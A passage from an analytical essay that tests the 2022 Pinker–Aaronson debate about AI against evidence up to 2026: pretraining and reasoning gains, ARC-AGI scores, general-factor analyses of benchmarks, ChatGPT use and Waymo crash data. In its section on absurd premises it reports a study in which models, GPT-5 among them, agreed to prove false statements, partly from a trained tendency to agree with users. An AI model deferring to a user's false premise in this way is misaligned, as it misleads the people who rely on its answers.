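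A 2025 study at Tsinghua University provides some independent support for this. The researchers gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. By that count, models without reinforcement learning did as well as or better than the versions with it. The training seemed to make good reasoning more frequent rather than create it. But someone who needs an answer can't use a model that is right once in 200 attempts unless they can recognise the correct answer, so making good reasoning frequent is a large part of the achievement.

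### Whether larger pretraining stopped paying

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Marcus, who had written in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", said he had been right.

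OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It solved 37% of the AIME problems, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, so scaling up pretraining still helped. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87%. GPT-4.5 also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input text.

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training computation than GPT-4.5, which broke the pattern of earlier generations. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could get more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another huge pretraining run, but didn't have time before the release to scale up the reinforcement learning until the total matched GPT-4.5. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more computation again. If Epoch was right, extra computation was temporarily less useful for pretraining than for reinforcement learning, which is a weaker claim than Marcus's that deep learning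 was hitting a wall.

Better evidence came in November 2026, when Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He measured it before any later training, so it shows the contribution of pretraining alone. The test text was code from OpenAI's own software that the company had kept out of training. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to answer open questions in mathematics. These losses correspond to average probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

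Pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Three years of work at the earlier rate lowered the loss by less than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while at the later rate OpenAI matched that step in about six months.

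OpenAI released o1, o3 and GPT-5 during the slow years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from a chart that OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. This supports the reports of late 2024 and is the best evidence so far against the simple version of scaling. But pretraining then improved faster than before, so it was wrong to infer in 2024 that it was finished. Raschka takes the same chart as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued.

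Even the fast period isn't clear evidence that scale caused the progress. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation, because without that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from larger runs. He mentions that laboratories also adjust the share of code in the training text, and more code would lower the loss on a test made of code. OpenAI attributes the progress to long-term research and investment in computation together, and only partly to AI automation of its research. The curve also covers only one company, and Microsoft's head of AI, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, objects that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

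At Anthropic, automation may matter more. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that the evaluation organisation METR found abilities improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI systems doing AI research had probably caused most of the acceleration. In 2022, Pinker could fairly say that AI had nothing like the process by which each infection causes more. If METR is right, AI now has the beginnings of such a process, which can speed up both larger training runs and new methods.

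### Puzzles that need a new rule each time

A model can do well on a mathematics competition partly because it has seen thousands of similar problems. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to reduce this advantage by giving each task a different, unstated rule. A task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which applying the rule to the first grid produces the second. The solver then has to apply the same rule to a new grid. In a typical easy task, the first grid in each pair might contain open and closed blue outlines, and the second is the same except that the closed ones are filled with yellow. Most people would see the rule after two or three examples.

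Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, made a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, in which several rules often interact. OpenAI's models scored as follows:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 10% | 0.8% |
| o3, medium reasoning (spring 2025) | 53% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 86% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | over 90% | 92.5% |

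The first three rows come closest to testing pretraining alone, and they support Pinker and Marcus. Over five years, larger models raised the score from zero to 10%, while the big rise came with reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's score reached 53% two months before its pretraining loss began to fall quickly, so faster pretraining can't explain the first half of that climb.

Using more computation for each answer also improved results. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computation. That is about five points for every tenfold increase, close to the four points that Barak had estimated for larger models in 2022.

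A result from June 2024 shows how hard it is to assign credit for the progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example grids and kept those that gave the right results. He got 50% on the public puzzles, while GPT-4o by itself solved fewer than 10%. His system was a hybrid, because a network proposed explicit rules and an interpreter checked them exactly. It also used brute-force computation, because it relied on making thousands of attempts at each puzzle.

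Another weakness of high scores is that a developer can raise them by training a model on similar puzzles, whereas Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning. The early o3 had trained on 75% of the puzzles in the public training set for ARC-AGI-1. The fall to 3.0% on a harder set suggests that its skill was fairly narrow, and the later rise to 92.5% doesn't by itself show whether the newer models learn more efficiently or have had more practice.

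### The same model with and without its memory

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. People solved every game, but full marks at launch required matching the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

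All the leading models scored below 1% at launch. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 30.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% despite having solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and may have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but scored below the older model on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

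OpenAI then looked into why its model had done so badly. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, and ARC Prize's harness deleted that reasoning after each move. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

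In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the next model under both conditions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features the model's developer designed for it.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
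| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra gained 37 points from the adapter, which left its parameters unchanged. The gain didn't come from more computation either, since the runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved under both conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights a run with the adapter in which Astra did no private reasoning. It still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than it did on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

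Another pair of scores also suggests that memory is the cause. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no private reasoning and 17.5% with a little. A likely explanation is that without private reasoning, the model works through the problem in text that the harness keeps, whereas with a little, it does that work in private reasoning, which the harness discards.

The adapter contains nothing about the games, so the ability to work out their rules was in the model, and TNW's title is only half right to credit the harness. By contrast, researchers at Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness they had built for a particular game, and it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In that case, people had supplied much of the intelligence. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that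 include knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

The model also matters a great deal when the harness is held fixed. On the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 55 points, more than the adapter added to Astra's score. Sol did not come close to solving the games even when it had access to its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies and thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. This is sensible for ranking companies, but human players remember why they made their last move, so the adapter is closer to the human test in that respect. With the adapter, Astra at maximum reasoning needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and goals.

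EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two results at the end of October. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its software, far above the official 30.2%. This is a developer's figure for its own product, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's measurements.

### Who can claim the reasoning models

In July 2025, Marcus argued that the newest systems had vindicated his decades-old claim that neural networks need help from symbolic systems, because companies were now connecting their models to code interpreters. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, xAI's Grok 4 scored 25% without tools and 39% with them.

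The word "tools" understates his case, because on ARC-AGI-3 Astra came close to what he had called a paradigm shift in 2022, a language model combined with a memory for propositions. It kept notes in a compact algebraic notation on the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans. In a more elaborate harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

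But Astra's trained network produced the notation and the maze solver itself, using a place to write and a way to run code that engineers had provided. Alexander bet in 2022 that AGI would not require "deliberately added" symbolic systems, and Astra's would probably not count as deliberately added. Results in mathematics are also evidence that such additions aren't needed. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that relied on formal logic. A year later, DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, without a formal proof checker.

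Defenders of scale often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning, keep beating systems that rely on knowledge people built into them. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers fits this description, and long reasoning is a kind of search. The reasoning models therefore support Sutton's thesis, but it is broader than the claim Pinker disputed, which was about enlarging models like GPT-3. Sutton has doubted that language models are a good example of his thesis, because they learn so much from text that people wrote.

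The critics were therefore right about the 2022 recipe, which scored 10% on ARC-AGI-1 on its own. They were less right about how to improve on it, because human feedback, checkable rewards and longer reasoning all work on the same kind of network, and none of them required the thought Pinker considered necessary about how to represent intentions or propositions. OpenAI credits Astra to its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and nobody has published an experiment that separates their contributions.

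In a 2026 post about new paradigms, Alexander argued that needing a new idea might delay AGI only briefly. Companies have little reason to search hard for a different approach while the present one keeps improving, he wrote, but if it stalled, they could all turn their researchers to the problem at once. This is plausible for ideas like the one behind o1, which arrived around the time pretraining gains were slowing. But his argument holds only if money and researchers can produce an idea on demand.

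The missing idea most often suggested is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release. Astra can record what it discovers about a game in its notes, but its parameters stay the same however many games it plays. Some critics think continual learning requires a different kind of network. Others think companies could already do it but don't bother because they replace their models every few months.

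## 2023 to 2026: whether AI abilities rise together

In 2023, researchers began to check whether machines that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, as people do. By then there were enough language models to study them much as psychologists study people who take IQ tests. A researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, and then finds the principal components, as in the calculation of g.

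*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme results that such a table could show. At one extreme, each benchmark (a standard set of test questions for AI) measures a separate ability, and a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on another. At the other, a single general factor accounts for everything the scores have in common.

Neither Pinker nor Aaronson proposed this test, but their views imply different results. If intelligence is a set of gadgets, as Pinker held, the correlations should be low, or the tests should fall into separate groups, with scores in each group rising when developers work on it. If models have one growing ability, as Aaronson suggested, nearly all the correlations should be clearly positive and one component should dominate. That component should also predict scores on tests not used to calculate it.

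The test could weaken Aaronson's position more than Pinker's. Unrelated scores would be strong evidence against a single growing ability. A large first component in machines' scores would be less of a problem for Pinker, because it could be just a summary. He already accepted g as a summary of human scores, comparing it to a pentathlon score, and denied only that it was a mechanism.

### One ability or three

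In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models, including several sizes of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from a large collection called HELM. Scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors fitted the scores best and together captured 82% of the variation. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension (such as summarising an article), reasoning (such as solving mathematics problems) and language modelling (predicting the next token).

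This result favours Pinker, and so does the effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), which could not happen if both depended on a single ability. But developers deliberately tune models away from predicting ordinary text, so the loss is unsurprising and may not matter to users. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of the largest InstructGPT model, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, while the next best model scored 1.0. Burnell and colleagues described the statistical fit as somewhat poor.

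*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) used a much bigger sample from a public leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models, many of them slight variations on one another, and kept 591. All 66 correlations between their twelve tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, while the human figure is usually 40 to 50%.

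Ilić and Gignac had planned to test a structure with four narrower abilities, taken from research on human intelligence, but it produced impossible values. They built the structure they reported, a general factor plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading, after seeing the data, so it needs checking on other models. The choice of tests probably also raised the correlations. Nine of the twelve came from one benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability. They therefore wrote of "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence".

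Part of the conflict between these two studies comes from the method. Burnell and colleagues used a procedure that divides the shared variation among several factors and lets those factors correlate. Their comprehension and reasoning factors did so at 0.51. One can work out from their average correlation how large a first principal component the same table must have:

(1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27 = 0.58

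So a single weighted sum would capture at least 58% of the variation in the data that seemed to show three abilities.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores and gave every benchmark some weight. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming. Together, the three captured about 97% of the variation.

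Three more studies found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the 96 entries with a score on every test in a July 2026 copy of that leaderboard. Some entries are the same model with different reasoning settings. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, had complete scores for only 19 models.

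| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | at least 58%, from the average correlation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

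The number of further factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Kaiser's rule keeps every component that captures more variation than a single test. Parallel analysis keeps only components larger than those found in a table of random numbers, and is usually stricter. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues (2026) used Kaiser's rule, along with a threshold for the total variation captured, and found eight factors among 60 models on 44 benchmarks. They also had far more tests than most of the other studies, which makes separate abilities more likely to show up. The *ADELE technical blog* likewise attributes the conflicting counts partly to tests that cover too few of the relevant abilities.

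### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the strong correlations to put all models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. To compare models that never took the same test, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for a model's expected score is

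score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises beyond that point. For example, Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

They fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks link the old ones to the new ones. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in the published index, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). It has since extended the index to 41 benchmarks.

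Like IQ, the index is a poor measure of how much smarter one system is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step on both scales. A rise from 130 to 140 therefore need not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150.

The index also cannot show by itself that models have one ability, because its formula assumes this. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula's fit to the data is better evidence. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

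Capability also predicted a measure outside the index, the length of tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a person would need. The fit was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the median for individual benchmarks was 0.62. One would expect this if Aaronson were right. But both quantities have risen over time, and Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark.

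### Newer models are better at everything

Release dates alone can produce a large first component. Suppose that ten abilities have nothing to do with each other, but developers work on all ten every year. If the release date accounts for 70% of the variation on each test and the rest is unrelated, any two tests will correlate at 0.7. The first component will then capture

(1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.73

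This is close to what the studies found, in a world that Pinker would recognise as his own.

Krakauer checked how much of the real correlation comes from dates. On his five benchmarks, the date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores. If it accounted for 60% on each and nothing else connected them, the first component would capture 68% of the total variation, but it captured 90%. Krakauer then subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, to compare each model with what was normal for its date. The first component still captured 77% of the remaining variation, compared with the roughly 20% expected from five unrelated tests.

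Zhu made a similar adjustment with newer models. Release date accounted for half of the variation in the main factor, and removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to about 60%. Size matters too, since companies release small and large models at the same time. According to Zhu's summary of *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Kearns removed the effect of model size and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The lower figure is about what is usual for people, though the tests are very different. So date and size explain much of the pattern, but a general factor remains after either adjustment.

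Krakauer also argued that the factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% in the following six months, and 64% after that. He acknowledged that the last figure comes from four models, too few to establish a trend. The fall may also be partly due to tests that had become too easy. If every new model scores around 90%, chance errors make up more of the small remaining differences. Zhu's 79%, from a larger and later sample, gives little sign of a collapse.

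Another of Krakauer's findings is mostly a result of arithmetic. After removing the first component, he found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and took this as evidence of underlying specialisation. His five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing the component amounts to subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

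The correlations that remained positive are more informative. Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores on graduate-level science questions, and scores in school mathematics with scores in writing short programs. This is modest evidence of two narrower abilities below the general one.

### Two explanations for the same table

Subtracting the effects of date and size is fair to Pinker but can be unfair to Aaronson. If larger training runs improve every ability at once, as Aaronson would hope, the subtraction removes the evidence of it. The important question is why all the scores rise with time and size.

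Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability requires separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. The first is close to Aaronson's position and the second to Pinker's. Benchmark scores look almost the same in both worlds.

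The title refers to a small difference that favours the contingent world. In Epoch AI's data, the first component captured only about half the variation, probably because the benchmarks were more varied and included video, computer use and a factory-building game. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the tests look more alike than they are. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

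Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar work, and its models did not become equally outstanding at mathematics. Ho and colleagues found the same kind of specialisation when they compared actual scores with their formula's predictions. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence for the contingent world, though such training could also improve other skills.

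The best evidence for the deep world comes from the model families that Ruan and colleagues studied. Within a family, the developer uses the same methods and text and changes mainly the amount of computation. The first component rose in step with the logarithm of that computation, with a fit above 0.9. The larger models improved at history, programming and common sense without separate work on each. This is hard to reconcile with Pinker's picture of better and better gadgets.

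A correlation between scores still doesn't show that the models contain one general ability. The training text includes history, programs and everyday reasoning, so a larger network could learn more of each separately. Thomson's model of many independent abilities shows that the scores would correlate even then. Nearly all the models in these studies also have the same basic design and learned from overlapping collections of web text, so a correlation across them reflects how developers build them and cannot show what happens inside any one of them.

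The choice of tests also affects the result. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight in their index, without any change in the models.

Epoch AI suggested telling the two worlds apart by giving models an unusual test that nobody has trained them for and seeing whether the scores follow the first component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Zhu ran a less demanding test, leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools did not form a factor of their own, but three factors predicted their scores slightly better than one did. With the variance of each benchmark set to 1, the average squared error was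 lower by 0.037. Three factors also did better on the other eight benchmarks, but the advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore seems to lose some information, though not much for tests of this kind.

### Uneven scores

These correlations don't show whether a model is equally good at everything. Suppose three models score 30%, 60% and 90% on one test and 1%, 2% and 3% on another. The correlation is 1 and the first component captures all the variation, yet every model fails almost all of the second test. A test on which every model scores zero has no variation to correlate, so it usually drops out of the analysis.

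The models that Ilić and Gignac studied were uneven in this way. They averaged 65% on high-school US history questions but 18% on primary-school mathematics word problems. Guessing explains some of the gap, because the history questions were multiple choice, with four options, and the mathematics problems were not. After a standard correction for guessing, the history score is still just over 50%. Few people who could answer that many of the history questions would fail four out of five of the mathematics problems. The two scores nonetheless correlated at 0.67, so models that were better at history were usually better at mathematics too.

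That gap narrowed because mathematics improved faster. In Krakauer's data, competition mathematics scores rose by 34 percentage points a year and MMLU scores by 9, although MMLU had less room to rise. Abilities can therefore improve together at very different speeds.

Large gaps between AI abilities remained in 2026, but in less familiar areas. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did far worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games than its success in mathematics would suggest, though GPT-6 Astra had closed most of that gap by September. A gap that shrinks this quickly is a poor basis for claiming that machines will never do something. But one gap closing doesn't show that gaps in general are shrinking, since researchers design new benchmarks to find whatever current models do badly.

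Pinker's remark that it makes no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3 now looks wrong in one respect. Researchers have hundreds of language models to compare, so they can rank GPT-3 among them much as an IQ test ranks a person among people, and the ranking is informative about many kinds of written test. His more important claim, that a general factor of this kind doesn't explain how anything works, is compatible with all of these studies.

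For Aaronson, the results justify treating a model's success on several benchmarks as evidence about how it would do on similar ones, but not extending the same reasoning to superintelligence. A superintelligent model would also have to be good at tasks unlike any of the tests in the table, and nobody can calculate how well a model would do at those from the size of the first component.

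## What the two men expected, checked against 2026

Pinker and Aaronson mostly debated concepts, but they also made claims about the AI systems of 2022 and the years ahead that anyone can now check. Few were firm forecasts. Pinker mostly expressed doubts, while Aaronson mostly predicted that certain questions would soon be answered, without saying what the answers would be.

### Email, articles and legal briefs

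In the essay that Aaronson published in June 2022, Pinker wrote that "no one is using GPT-3 to answer their email". He said the same of articles and legal briefs, except when someone wanted to show how well GPT-3 could imitate one. He used this as evidence that GPT-3 only extrapolates text and has no way to take in or express an intention, which would make it useless for writing that has a purpose.

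The claim was too strong even then. In March 2021, OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and that it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. One start-up, OthersideAI, had built a tool that turned a few notes into a complete email. Pinker was closer to the truth about articles. The best-known GPT-3 article, published in The Guardian in September 2020, was a demonstration that the paper's editors had assembled from eight outputs.

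His claim is false of GPT-3's successors. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, used software to classify a large sample of conversations. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. Around two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or comment on the user's own text, so people often supply the intention and leave the wording to the model.

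Lawyers use ChatGPT too, sometimes with serious consequences. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings. One would expect a text extrapolator to invent cases with plausible names, so Pinker had identified a real weakness, though he was wrong that it would keep people from using the system.

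### Blunders and absurd premises

Alexander expected each larger GPT to avoid the blunders of the one before. Asked whether this would happen, Pinker answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". Read strictly, Alexander's claim fails if even one blunder survives into the next model, so Pinker was right to doubt it. Even in 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored below its predecessor on one unfamiliar puzzle game. But if the question is whether most published blunders disappear within a few years, Alexander was right, as his bet on pictures showed. Pinker also wrote that success would not change his mind about general intelligence, so little in his argument depended on this prediction.

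Aaronson addressed some of the same questions in his forecast. He wrote that by the end of the decade people would know "vastly more" about what language models could do, including whether the models would learn to reject absurd premises and avoid contradicting themselves. He called greater clarity "virtually guaranteed", but he didn't predict that the models would succeed.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested models on premises that are false but not absurd. The researchers altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that each asked for a proof of a false statement. For example, a problem whose correct answer is 4 might become a request to prove that the answer is 5. GPT-5 did best of the models they tested, but it still went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

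This is a much harder test than Davis's question about when a dead cow would be alive again, because exposing a false theorem can take mathematical work. When a user asks for a proof of a mistaken conjecture, a model may give a bad answer because it can't detect the error or because training has made it too likely to agree with users. Both probably contribute, since the models accepted false statements more often when they couldn't solve the original problem.

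*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models contradict themselves. The researchers asked a model for an example of a concept, such as a particular kind of rhyme, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the example was correct. They scored inconsistency from 0, where the two answers always agree, to 1, where they agree no more often than chance. GPT-4o scored about 0.6, while the small reasoning model o3-mini scored close to zero. This shows that frequent self-contradiction isn't inevitable in language models, but it doesn't prove that reasoning made the difference, because the two models also differ in other ways.

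### Driving

Pinker's clearest forecast was about AI drivers. In the July exchange that Aaronson published, Pinker wrote that he would have expected AI to surpass human drivers years earlier, but that this now appeared to be "years if not decades away". He chose driving because it looks easy, with a simple goal and only three degrees of freedom for the driver to control.

Aaronson replied that the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, already seemed "very near" the safety of human drivers. He was more confident about a taxi service in a single city with detailed maps. He called the data incomplete and invited readers to correct him.

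Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs such services without anyone at the wheel. Waymo counts 220.6 million of these miles up to March 2026, of which 80.6 million were in Phoenix, 67.1 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 51.8 million in Los Angeles, 15.8 million in Austin and 5.4 million in Atlanta. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), this was the first of the company's analyses to include Atlanta. The comparison is with human drivers in the same areas, and it includes crashes that were somebody else's fault:

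| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% fewer |

The gap between Waymo and human drivers varies with the city and the type of crash. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 62% fewer in Los Angeles. At the human rate, there would have been 340 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 13. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 139 and 73. A careful driver can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid pulling out in front of someone.

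The figures for serious crashes are uncertain because they rest on very few events. Human drivers would have had about 50 serious crashes over this distance, and a 94% reduction leaves three. A standard 95% interval around three events runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 82%, which would still be a large improvement, to 99%.

Aaronson had imagined self-driving cars that cause a tenth as many deaths per mile, but deaths alone are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars do. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so at that rate one would expect only two or three over the distance Waymo had covered.

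Waymo publishes these numbers about itself, but it has to report such crashes to the US road safety regulator, and other researchers can download the records. Its human benchmark leaves out freeways and adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. None of the cities has much snow. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it compares Waymo with existing traffic, not with a sober, attentive person. Many crashes by human drivers go unreported, which should make Waymo look worse by comparison. The company corrects for this when it compares crashes with any injury, but not when it compares those with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

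A peer-reviewed study and an outside analysis also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises the study, in which Waymo's own researchers examined 56 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. The outside analysis came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a human driver would normally have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million.

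Crash counts also miss some bad driving. During the 2025 school year, officials in Austin recorded around twenty cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software that December. No child was hurt in those cases, so they don't appear in the table.

Self-driving taxis took years rather than decades, at least in mapped, mostly warm cities. The peer-reviewed evidence arrived about three years after Pinker wrote. His forecast is still open for a car that can drive anywhere a person can, in any weather. Aaronson had limited his claim to single cities with detailed maps, and with that condition he was right.

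### Fear and regulation

Aaronson also forecast that regulation and fear would slow the adoption of self-driving cars "or maybe even prevent it entirely", even once they were safer than human drivers. He thought the crashes would be too strange for people to accept, and imagined a car that mistakes the pattern on a pedestrian's shirt for a green light. A commenter called Edmond objected that this might be a legitimate preference, because people may dislike the idea of being killed by a machine's stupid mistake so much that they would accept a higher risk of being killed by a human's. Aaronson asked whether those who preferred the lower risk would at least be free to choose it.

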